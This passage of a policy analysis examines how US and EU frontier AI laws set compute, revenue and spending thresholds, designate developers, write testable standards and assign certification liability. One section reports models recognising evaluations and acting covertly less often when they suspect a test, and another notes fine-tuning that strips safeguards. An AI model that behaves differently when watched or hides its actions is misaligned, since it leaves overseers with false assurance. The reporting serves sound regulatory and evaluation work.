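The tuner's status depends on whether the computing used in the original training run counts as its own. In New York, its finished model is a frontier model because the total includes the original run. But New York defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing, and the tuner has not. The FRONTIER Act's wording is looser, and the Commerce Department could argue that anyone who further trains a model above the threshold has trained a frontier model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. The tuner used one four-hundredth, so it normally would not be responsible as the provider.

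Leaving responsibility with the original developer is sensible for most fine-tuning, which makes a model better at, say, processing insurance claims. But a small amount of training can also remove a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues (2023) did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. No compute threshold will catch fine-tuning this small, and the original developer may be in a country where an American regulator can't reach it.

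The most serious gap in the American texts is that they leave out the distiller. It meets the states' revenue test and both of the July bill's tests for a large developer, but it has no duties because every tier starts at 10^26 operations. In Europe it is above the compute threshold. If it had used only 5 × 10^24 operations, the Commission could still have designated its model based on the model's capabilities. The preamble to the EU Act also includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data in the total, which the American definitions don't mention.

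### How well compute predicts capability

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made the distiller's case plausible in December 2024 with its V3 model. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula for training compute gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

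The compute needed to reach a given level of performance has also been falling. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that it had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. The 10^26 threshold dates from an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. Three years at the central rate is four and a half halvings, or a factor of about 23, so a developer in late 2026 could get from roughly 4 × 10^24 operations what would have taken 10^26 when the order was signed. At the ends of the range, the factor is about 6 or about 150. The calculation is rough, because the study's data stop in 2023 and some of these gains may appear only in very large training runs, but even a factor of 6 puts a good deal of capability below the threshold.

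Among the leading models, more training compute also does not always mean better performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the weaker GPT-4.5, because it had focused more on reinforcement learning after the main run. Developers can also let a finished model run for longer before it answers, which improves its performance without adding to its training compute.

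Compute is still useful because it easily separates the companies that might have a frontier model from the many thousands that certainly don't. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend it as a first filter for identifying which models regulators should look at more closely. The EU uses it roughly this way. In the American texts, compute is closer to the whole test, since a model below the threshold isn't examined further.

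The line also catches more models every year as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. It found that a line set at a fixed fraction of the largest training run so far would catch a much steadier number, around 15 new models a year.

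These are counts of models, and one company may train a dozen. The money tests cut the number of companies further. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the July bill's top tier at "roughly five companies". Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored it, spoke of a "handful" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The sponsors seem to have chosen the thresholds with particular companies in mind. That is a reasonable way to start, but it gives little guidance about when to change them.

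### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued for a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in June 2025. They would regulate large frontier AI developers as companies, much as governments supervise banks and insurers. A company would enter the category if its total spending on AI research and development passed a threshold, such as $1 billion a year.

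Ball and Ramakrishnan favor a spending test partly because AI techniques change. Developers had just made large gains with reasoning models outside the traditional training run, which is what compute thresholds were designed to measure. A company's research budget covers whatever technique it is using. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the danger doesn't belong to any single model. A lab might let a spy steal its methods, or put an unreleased model to work on its own research with too little supervision. These are failures in how a company runs itself, and rules that apply model by model are likely to miss them. A spending test would also exempt a small firm that trained one large model.

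Critics can point to the distiller, which is not among the top ten companies by spending but has a model nearly as good as the best. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a small developer might build something dangerous. They reply that the worst capabilities will probably appear first at the companies that spend the most, and that if small companies could build catastrophic systems, regulating developers would not be enough, whatever trigger the law used. The first argument is convincing, but the second is less so, because a law can be worth applying to a dangerous developer that earns $900 million a year and is easy to find, even if it doesn't stop them all.

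Spending is also hard to measure. Ball's own draft statute counts only spending that is predominantly for frontier AI research and appears as such under standard accounting rules, and it excludes general overhead. The July bill counts anything attributable to AI development, training, security or evaluation, including work on non-frontier systems. A carmaker's self-driving program would count, although the carmaker would also need a general-purpose model above 10^26 operations before it had any duties under the bill. The bill counts money when a company pays or incurs it, even if the accounts spread the cost over several years, so a lab that bought $3 billion of chips for training could pass the spending threshold in a day. If the lab also used those chips to answer customers' questions, it would have to divide the cost, and the definition includes no method for doing so.

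Whatever the financial test, a company can try to avoid it by putting its lab in a separate subsidiary. The affiliate rule is supposed to prevent this, but it is poorly drafted in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives. The definition covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled through one, or shares an owner through one. That wording leaves out a parent that owns its lab directly. New York's definition includes direct control. A court would probably try to read the federal definition to include it too, but Congress could fix the problem more reliably by adding the words "directly or".

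The July bill's definitions also set no percentage for control. Ball sets it at 25 percent of the voting interests, among other tests, which matters for labs with large corporate investors. Microsoft, for example, held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring. If those shares carried proportional votes, Ball's test would have made the two companies affiliates and combined their revenue and spending.

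A spending test of $1 billion a year covers the startup and the giant but not the tuner or the distiller. It therefore closes the gap left by a revenue test but not the one left by a compute test. The July bill combines the tests with "and", so a developer that fails any one of them escapes the upper tiers. A drafter who worries more about missing a dangerous developer could use "or" instead, and cover any developer of a general-purpose model that either passes 10^26 operations or spends $1 billion on AI in three years. That would put the startup, the giant and the distiller in the same tier. It would also bring in some companies with large budgets and mediocre models, a drawback the drafter would have to accept to avoid judging the models themselves.

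### Registration, notification and exit

A company enters the American categories automatically, as it would have under S. 3312. California doesn't require companies to register, so a regulator has to work out which ones are covered. New York requires registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes materially out of date.

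The July FRONTIER bill copies this arrangement, with yearly renewal and a public list of the companies that have filed. A developer that newly qualifies as large gets 90 days to file. Operating without a statement is illegal, but the statement isn't a license, because the developer only has to file and pay.

Both registration provisions require the company's names, addresses, significant owners and contact people. Neither lists training compute, revenue or AI spending among the required contents, though the officials who design the forms could probably add them. A company that believes it isn't covered files nothing, so the regulator hears only from those that agree they are. It would be more useful to require a one-page annual return from every developer above, for instance, a tenth of the compute threshold, which would include the distiller. Each developer would give its figures and its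 reasons for thinking it isn't covered.

The timing of the tests affects how companies leave a tier. New York's test uses the previous calendar year, so a developer can know its status each January. The federal bill's test is recalculated on the first day of every month over the preceding 36 months. A developer that made one enormous purchase could drop out of the large tier three years later without having changed its models. A company can't really leave the lowest tier, because a frontier developer is one that "has trained" a frontier model. But an inactive company has few duties in that tier, since most arise when a developer releases a new model.

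Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 condition or learning that it will. Providers often learn this before training begins, because they have planned the run. With the notice, a provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. If a provider does not give notice, the Commission can designate the model anyway. It can also designate other models on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

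A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has detailed new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. The Commission must publish the list of designated models and keep it up to date.

The right to rebut the presumption becomes more useful each year because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might have been among the best in 2023 and be far behind in 2026. The presumption still applies to that model, but its provider now has a good argument for rebutting it.

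### MetLife and the risks of official judgment

American financial regulators have a longer record with designation, and it isn't encouraging. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary, put nonbank financial companies under Federal Reserve supervision if their distress could threaten the country's financial stability. Designation requires a two-thirds vote of the council, including the Secretary's. The council must give the company notice, a chance for a hearing and written reasons, and must reconsider the designation every year. The company can sue within 30 days.

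In December 2014 the council designated MetLife, the largest life insurer in the United States. MetLife sued, and on 30 March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer, of the federal district court in Washington, struck down the designation in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. She found fault with the council's reasoning, though nobody disputed that MetLife was enormous.

In guidance published in 2012, the council said it would assess a company's vulnerability to financial distress. For MetLife, it assumed distress and considered only the consequences, while denying that it had changed its approach. An agency may change its approach, but it must acknowledge the change and explain it. Judge Collyer also found that the council had assumed large losses for MetLife's creditors and trading partners without estimating their size or showing how they would spread to the wider economy. The council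 had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. On this point, she relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for ignoring cost when it decided whether to regulate power plants.

The government appealed, then dropped the case in January 2018 under President Trump. By the end of that year the council had released the three other nonbank companies it had designated, leaving no companies in the category.

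The council has rewritten its approach at least twice since. Its 2019 guidance required it to address risky activities across the industry before singling out a company, to assess how likely the company was to get into distress, and to designate it only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. In November 2023, under President Biden, the council removed all three requirements. Congress did not amend the statute on these points, so a company's chance of designation has depended a good deal on who was president.

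An American official with the power to designate AI developers would face the same questions about the distiller: how likely its model is to contribute to a catastrophe, how bad that would be, and what regulation would cost the company. A life insurer's losses can be estimated from its balance sheet, but there is hardly any record from which to estimate the harm from a model that might help someone make a weapon, and nobody has the numbers a judge might want.

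Congress could prevent much of this by settling these questions in the statute. It could let an official designate a developer on evidence of its model's capabilities, without estimating the probability of harm, and could state whether the cost to the company matters. The official would still need to follow published criteria and explain any departure from them. Delay is harder to prevent. MetLife's case took fifteen months from designation to judgment, and an AI developer can replace its leading model two or three times in that period. An automatic threshold avoids the delay in obvious cases and leaves designation for the few developers it misclassifies.

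### Changing the thresholds

Any number in these laws will go out of date, and the July FRONTIER bill makes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for revising the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and publish the conclusion with its basis, but can only raise them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects to this limit, and the objection is valid even by the bill's own standard. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best covers the developers who present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. If those advances made a dangerous capability achievable with 3 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary would need to lower the compute threshold to meet that requirement but would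 have no power to do so.

A good argument for raising the threshold is that, as computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies will pass 10^26 operations with models nowhere near the frontier. By then, banks, hospitals and governments may have defenses against what such models can do. Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends partly on whether a given capability stays dangerous once it is common. Help with phishing emails probably matters less once everyone has filters trained against it, but help with making a pathogen is still dangerous however many models can provide it.

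The sponsors may have wanted to assure small developers that an official couldn't suddenly add them to the category, since the bill's supporters present it as protecting startups. Congress could give that assurance and still allow the threshold to be lowered, for example by setting a floor of 10^25 operations and requiring the same 180 days' notice the bill requires for increases.

The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's compute threshold through secondary legislation, subject to objection by the European Parliament and the member states' governments. California's threshold is set in statute, so only the legislature can change it, but the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates each year from 2027. New York's new office will include any recommended changes in an annual report, starting in January 2028.

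## Writing a standard that can be certified against

A certificate under S. 3312 would have meant little if the federal testing (TEVV) standard behind it required little, or if nobody could tell whether a system met it. The standards did not exist yet, so section 207, on certification, is mostly a procedure for writing them. The senators took much of it from car safety law.

### From enactment to the first certificate

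Under the U.S. Senate's 2024 text, the Secretary would first appoint an advisory committee of up to fifteen people from AI companies, universities, consumer groups and technology unions, among others. The committee would review every proposed standard, though the Secretary could ignore its advice. The Secretary would also draw up a three-year plan covering which standards to propose, in what order, and how to determine whether companies complied. The Secretary could issue standards only after sending this plan to the committee and Congress, although neither had to approve it. For each standard, the Secretary would then publish a notice, invite public comment and set its effective date.

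Suppose that the President had signed the bill on 1 January 2025.

| Step | Time limit in the bill | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary sets up the advisory committee | 180 days from enactment | 30 June 2025 |
| Secretary completes the certification plan | One year from enactment | 1 January 2026 |
| Secretary proposes a first standard for comment | None | 1 July 2026 (assumed) |
| Secretary issues the standard | None | 1 July 2027 (assumed) |
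| Standard takes effect | Normally 180 days to one year after issue | 29 December 2027 to 1 July 2028 |
| Secretary takes comments again and updates the standard | At least every two years | 1 July 2029 |

The two assumed dates allow six months after the plan to draft a standard and a year for comment and revision, which would be quick for a technical federal rule. On this schedule the department would still be revising its first standard in December 2026, and the first companies would certify about three years after enactment.

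It could take far longer, because the bill sets no deadline for issuing a standard. An advocacy group could sue over unreasonable delay, but judges usually give an agency a lot of time when Congress hasn't set a deadline. Meanwhile, nobody could enforce the duty to certify, because the bill doesn't authorize the Secretary to impose requirements on a critical-impact AI organization, or take enforcement action against it, before there is a standard relating to those requirements. That is fair to companies, which can't comply with a standard that doesn't exist, but it would also let a Secretary who disliked the law suspend the certification duty by not issuing one.

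Congress was stricter about cars. President Johnson signed the Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966, and the Act required a first set of standards, based on existing ones, by the end of January 1967. The government published them on 3 February. Deadlines work less well when an agency has to devise something new. In February 2008 Congress gave the Transportation Department three years to issue a rule requiring a better view behind cars, and let it set a new deadline if it couldn't meet that one. The department issued the final rule in 2014.

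A default would put more pressure on the department than a deadline alone. For example, Congress could require deployers to certify against a private standard named in the statute if no federal standard exists after 30 months. If the default were demanding enough, the industry would also have a reason to want the federal standard finished.

The bill also has a smaller gap when a standard is issued. A critical-impact AI organization must give the Secretary information from its risk assessment, but this duty ends for a given subject on the day the Secretary issues a relevant standard. The standard normally takes effect at least 180 days later, and until then the company might have to provide neither the information nor a certificate. A private body's standard could also end the duty, if the Secretary considered it appropriate. In that case no certificate would replace the information, because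 companies certify only against standards issued under section 207. Ending the duty only when a federal standard takes effect would fix both problems.

The committee improved the bill's treatment of private standards. The U.S. Senate's 2023 text required federal standards to "align with and be interoperable with" any relevant existing private standard. An industry group could have published a weak standard first and forced the Secretary to align federal standards with it. The 2024 text requires only that a federal standard not unintentionally contradict a private one, so the Secretary can still contradict it deliberately.

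A company could also apply for a temporary exemption from a standard. The Secretary would have to take public comment, publish reasons, and find that the exemption would help someone develop or evaluate a feature at least as safe and secure as the standard requires. This would suit a water company that wanted to try a control method nobody had foreseen when the standard was written. The bill doesn't limit how long an exemption can last, although each renewal needs a new application.

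### What "objective terms" means

Every TEVV standard would have to be "practicable", meet the need for safe, secure and transparent operation, and "be stated in objective terms". Section 30111 of title 49, in the U.S. Code's *Standards* (2009), requires nearly the same of car safety standards, with "motor vehicle safety" as the need. The senators also copied its rule on effective dates, but mistakenly changed "or" to "and". The car law forbids a date earlier than the 180th day after issue "or" later than one year after it. S. 3312 says that a standard may not take effect within 180 days "and" more than a year after issue. No date can meet both conditions, so the clause, read literally, forbids nothing. A judge would probably read it as if it said the same as the car law.

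The phrase "objective terms" has been litigated. In 1970 the federal car safety agency required cars to protect people in a crash even if they took no action, such as fastening a belt. In practice this meant airbags. Testers would drive a car into a barrier at 30 miles an hour with dummies in the seats, using instruments inside the dummies to record the forces on the head and chest. Chrysler, Ford and other manufacturers sued, and the Sixth Circuit decided the case in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972).

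The court found the standard practicable because the agency could require technology that manufacturers hadn't yet perfected, as long as the evidence showed that they could have it ready in time. The problem was the test dummy. Its specifications allowed either a stiff or a flexible neck, though the neck's stiffness changed the forces on the head, and they left similar freedom in the chest and skull. Two laboratories could follow the rules exactly, crash identical cars and get different results. The agency knew this and had promised not to penalize a manufacturer whose own test was sound if differences between the dummies could account for the government's different result.

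That promise did not satisfy the judges. They held that an objective test must be able to give identical results under identical conditions, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings, not anyone's opinion. They reasoned that a manufacturer facing penalties for being wrong needs to know that the government's test will give the same result as its own, and this applies directly to certification. In a later case that Ford brought, the Sixth Circuit recalled that it had declared the paragraph on dummies invalid and sent the matter back to the agency. One of the three judges, writing separately in *Chrysler Corp v Department of Transportation*, disagreed that the standard was invalid.

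The agency adopted a better dummy in 1973, but after more lawsuits and several policy changes, the law only began requiring automatic protection in American cars with the 1987 models.

*Chrysler* is one appeals court's reading of a law about cars, and a judge could decide that AI needs a looser reading. But courts often presume that when Congress reuses a phrase, it accepts the meaning judges have already given it. Any company fined under a TEVV standard would cite the case, so the Commerce Department would be wise to write standards that meet that court's test.

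### Three things a company could certify

The bill's definition of TEVV mixes measurable properties, such as a system's reliability on relevant tasks, with procedures, such as tracking incidents and giving people redress. The frontier laws add a third kind of requirement, that the company follow its own published plan. The table gives an invented example of each kind.

| What the company certifies | Sample requirement | Would two assessors agree? |
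|---|---|---|
| A measured result | In each of 1,000 published scenarios on the reference simulator, the software shall keep water pressure throughout the network above 20 pounds per square inch | Yes, if they test the same version of the software |
| A management process | At least once a year, the company shall assess the risks of its AI system and reduce any that exceed its risk tolerance | Yes on whether it made an assessment, often no on whether the assessment was any good |
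| Adherence to its own framework | The company shall follow the frontier AI framework on its website | It depends on how precisely the company wrote the framework |

The water-pressure requirement would probably pass the *Chrysler* test, provided that the department specified the simulator as carefully as the car agency eventually specified its dummy. But passing the requirement would prove little. If software completes 1,000 independent and realistic trials without failing, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the number of trials.) A controller that adjusts the pumps once a minute makes about 526,000 adjustments a year, so that limit would allow nearly 1,600 failures a year. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure. A pump simulator could run that many overnight,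 but a panel of biologists could not question a chatbot that many times in the same period.

Many AI systems also give different answers to the same input, so a standard for them has to allow a certain number of failures. Suppose it allows 10 failures in 1,000 trials. If the system's true failure rate is 0.5 percent, two careful assessors will reach different verdicts only about 3 percent of the time. If the true rate is exactly 1 percent, they will disagree nearly half the time by chance. The standard can still be objective, but it needs to fix the number of trials and specify what happens when two sets of results conflict.

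The best-known process standards for AI come from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI "management system", meaning the policies, roles, reviews and records through which an organization controls its use of AI. Companies can already get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited private body, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one.

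A process standard can cover dangers for which nobody has a test yet, and its records help investigators after an accident. But NIST's framework deliberately lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate. Two water companies with the same pump software could both follow the framework faithfully and honestly certify compliance, even if one accepts a burst main every year and the other accepts one every century. An assessor can make the sample requirement more precise by asking for a dated report signed by an officer, but this only makes the paperwork easier to check. Someone who reads "this company is certified" as "this company's AI is safe" will therefore be misled.

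When the standard is a company's own framework, how reliably an assessor can certify compliance depends on the framework's wording. One developer might promise not to release a model that could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon "without appropriate safeguards". Another might promise to run a named set of 200 laboratory questions before each release, and to put any model that scores above 60 percent behind a filter that blocks 99 percent of a fixed list of dangerous requests. Two assessors would agree far more often on whether the second developer had kept its promise. But a law that punishes companies for breaking their frameworks gives them a reason to prefer vague promises like the first.

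The U.S. House text of the July FRONTIER bill partly counters this. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. A framework would have to cover the developer's risk thresholds, its tests against those thresholds and its release decisions, among other subjects, but the bill doesn't say how high any threshold should be. An auditor would report each year on whether the developer had "substantially complied", which leaves room for argument even when the framework is precise. Unlike S. 3312, the bill would not suspend the main duty if the official was late. Large developers would have to publish a framework a year after enactment even if the Under Secretary had not finished the rules.

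A developer can also change its framework. The July bill requires it to publish a justification within 30 days after a material change, but not to get approval beforehand. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the earliest of these frameworks, and dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Certificates of compliance from before and after that change would look the same but cover different promises. A certificate should at least name the version of the framework it covers and attach a copy.

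### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The July FRONTIER bill would hold the largest developers to more than their own promises. A licensed private assessor (an IVO) would judge whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) calls this the benchmark for the IVO's assessment.

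Two assessors might both expect a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and agree that its worst plausible misuse would kill 100,000 people. If they value each life at $13 million, close to the figure the US Transportation Department uses, the loss would be $1.3 trillion. An assessor who puts the chance of that misuse at 1 percent gets an expected loss of $13 billion and passes the model. An assessor who puts it at 8 percent gets $104 billion and fails it.

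Gaps of this size are normal. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 percent. The two groups had months to discuss their reasons, but their estimates hardly converged. No test of a model could show whether the assessor who said 1 percent or the one who said 8 percent was right.

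The bill would require each IVO to submit its metrics and methods to the Under Secretary before getting a license, so an assessor couldn't make up a method for each client. But two IVOs could have different approved methods and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count, or over what period. And because the test compares totals, it allows a more useful model to carry more risk. If our model's benefits were $500 billion, both assessors would pass it, even if a $10 million safeguard could have halved the danger. A better test would be whether the developer has adopted every safeguard that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Assessors would still need to use judgment, but about smaller and more familiar quantities.

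Weighing benefits against risks is still legitimate. The US Food and Drug Administration does this when it approves a drug, and the public presumably cares more about the overall balance than about any single test score. But the FDA makes a decision and takes responsibility for it. A company that certified that its benefits outweighed its risks would be giving an opinion, which a prosecutor would struggle to prove false. The test therefore suits a license or an outside assessor's report much better than a company's certificate. The July bill leaves this judgment to the IVO.

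Later proposals differ on whether to set a standard. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, while the SAFE AI draft would require the models it covers to meet standards set by the government. The officials writing those standards would have to choose between measurement, process and judgment, as the Commerce Department would under S. 3312, and find tests that work on the most capable models.

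### How reliable AI safety tests are

A product can defeat an objective test by detecting it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognized an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but a language model can learn to tell a test from ordinary use without anyone intending it, because tests tend to look artificial and models learn from text that describes tests.

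Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group. This shows that models can often recognize a test when asked, but it doesn't show that they behave differently as a result.

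In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its users or secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, so the model would have met a standard with a 1 percent limit. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and when the researchers altered its reasoning to remove such thoughts, it acted covertly more often. Some of the improvement therefore probably occurred because the model thought it was being tested, and the researchers couldn't say how much.

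In early 2026, Apollo, an outside evaluator, declined to give a formal verdict on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, according to Anthropic's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model). Apollo had access to the model before its release and found no flagrant misbehavior, but didn't think it could learn much without a lot more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

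Results also depend on how the tester sets up the model and on the computer running the test. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 5 percent in one category of a published set of hacking tests. In 2024 Google's security researchers raised that score to 100 percent by giving the model a debugger and other tools and allowing it more attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei et al., 2025) found that an attacker with only eight hours on a single high-end chip could improve a model's score on a set of hacking problems by more than 40 percent over its starting level. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that the score on a popular coding test varied by 6 percentage points depending on how much memory and processing power each task received.

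These details matter for the same reason the dummy's neck did in *Chrysler*. If a standard requires only that a model score below 20 percent on a hacking test, a developer can comply by testing it badly. To meet *Chrysler*, the standard would have to fix the tools, the prompts, the number of attempts, the amount of computing power and the amount of extra training the tester may use. All of these choices would soon be out of date, because attackers can use new tools as soon as they come out. The two-year review in S. 3312 is too slow to keep up. A drafter could keep the score limit in the standard and put the test method in an annex that the Secretary can revise every few months.

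Safety tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails may have been given poor tools or may have held back. A certificate should therefore state only that a named version of the model stayed below a specified limit when tested by a specified method. A government laboratory could check that claim by repeating the test. On present evidence, no responsible officer should certify that a model cannot help anyone make a weapon.

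Tests of narrow systems are more reliable. Software that only sets pump speeds has no obvious way to learn to recognize a test, and engineers have decades of experience simulating water networks. The systems S. 3312 originally targeted may therefore have been easier to certify than the frontier models that lawmakers worry about now, at least where the deployer hasn't used a general-purpose chatbot to control the pumps.

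Even so, Europe's experience with such systems suggests that the standards would have been late. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI by the end of April 2025. Once the Commission lists one of these "harmonised standards" in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The two bodies missed the deadline. Their first draft for public comment, on quality management, came out on 30 October 2025. That month they also agreed to let some drafts skip a final vote, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The lack of standards was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to delay the high-risk rules.

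That first draft is a process standard. It sets out how a provider should organize its compliance work but sets no failure rate for any product. Committees can agree on a procedure more easily than on a number, so the Commerce Department's advisory committee, with fifteen members and a duty to produce "consensus recommendations", would also have been tempted to favor a process standard.

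## Drafting the certificate: who signs, what they state and what they must know

Section 207(e) of S. 3312 requires only a short certificate, even if the standard behind it is long. A critical-impact AI organization must certify to the Secretary of Commerce that each of its critical-impact systems complies with the applicable TEVV standards. It may not certify compliance if, "in exercising reasonable care", it has constructive knowledge that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. The law treats a person as having constructive knowledge of what reasonable care would have revealed.

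The U.S. Senate's 2023 text covers certification under the heading "Self-Certification of Compliance". The committee dropped "Self-" in 2024, although the company still certifies its own system, and added a sentence requiring the system's developer to supply information. Neither version names a signatory, requires the company to keep evidence or sets a date for certification. Under the 2024 text, a company must finish its risk assessment at least 30 days before it deploys a system, but it could apparently certify the system a year later.

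### The car maker's certificate

The wording comes from the car law's rule against careless certificates. Section 30115(a), in the United States Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020), bars a certificate that the maker "has reason to know" is false. The senators wrote "constructive knowledge" instead. Lawyers sometimes distinguish between having reason to know something, because the facts already in hand point to it, and having a duty to find out. "Constructive knowledge" covers that duty a little more clearly, so the change is a small improvement.

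Section 207(e) mentions only constructive knowledge, and it should also have mentioned actual knowledge. A neighboring law on car bumpers, in GovInfo's copy, covers both people who know a certificate is false and people who would have known if they had taken reasonable care. Judges are unlikely to excuse a deliberate liar because of the omission, but adding "knows or" would remove the argument.

A car maker certifies each vehicle on delivery to the dealer, so anyone can tell which car the certificate covers and when the maker vouched for it. AI software has no comparable point of delivery and can change overnight.

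The car law also forbids anyone to sell a new car that doesn't comply or has no certificate, but Section 207 has no matching ban. A company whose software fails the test would break the law by either not certifying or certifying falsely, but the section doesn't directly forbid it to keep running the software. Congress could ban operating a critical-impact system without a current certificate. This wouldn't create a license, because the company would still issue the certificate itself.

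### Five levels of fault

Suppose that a private company called Redwater Transmission uses a system called RouteAid to open and close switches when a power line is overloaded. Suppose also that a TEVV standard requires the system to relieve the overload in at least 995 of 1,000 simulated emergencies. Redwater tests version 4.1, which succeeds in 997. Then a developer called Calder AI replaces the model it supplies for RouteAid, and a Redwater technician installs the updated system as version 4.2. Redwater certifies that version 4.2 succeeded in 997 emergencies, but nobody has tested that version, and it would succeed in only 969. Calder's release note described the change, but it sat unread in a shared mailbox.

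| Level of fault | What the government must prove | Result for Redwater |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The certificate was false | Liable |
| Negligence | Redwater took less care than a reasonable company would | Liable, because it never compared the version it tested with the version it certified |
| Constructive knowledge | Reasonable care would have revealed the falsehood | Liable, because anyone who compared the versions or read the note would have seen it |
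| Actual knowledge | Redwater knew that the certificate was false | Probably not liable |
| Intent | Redwater meant to mislead the department | Not liable |

Negligence and constructive knowledge usually lead to the same result, but they would lead to different results if Calder secretly changed the model and kept the old version number. If Redwater had checked nothing, it would still have been careless. But a careful company would have missed the change too, so Redwater would not have had constructive knowledge, and S. 3312 would not punish it.

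"Probably" appears in the table because a company knows things only through its employees. The tester knew that the results were for version 4.1, and the technician knew that version 4.2 was running, but neither knew both facts. In 1987 a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees of the Bank of New England knew, but other courts have since refused to allow this. A law that required actual knowledge would therefore reward companies for not sharing information between departments.

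Strict liability is the easiest standard to enforce, but it would punish a company whose borderline system passed the company's own test and then failed the government's by chance. The drafter can avoid much of this problem by having the certificate state the result of a particular test, such as "Version 4.1 succeeded in 997 of 1,000 emergencies on 12 July". Strict liability would be fair for that statement because it stays true whatever the result of a later test, and Redwater controls every fact in it. Constructive knowledge suits statements that depend on somebody else, such as Calder.

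Neither version of the bill defines reasonable care. The Secretary could require companies to take minimum steps, such as running the standard's own test, confirming that the tested version is the one in service, sending the developer written questions and reading their own incident logs. Following the list shouldn't be a complete defense, or companies will stop there even when they have a particular reason to look further.

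### Who signs

Under S. 3312 the organization itself certifies compliance, so it could have a junior compliance officer sign. Congress specified the signers in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which it passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer each to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact.

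If officers only had to certify "based on their knowledge", those who knew least would be best protected. Section 302 therefore also requires the officers to certify that they have set up internal controls that bring material information to them, and that they have recently evaluated whether those controls work. Many companies respond by having managers at each level sign an internal certificate for the level above.

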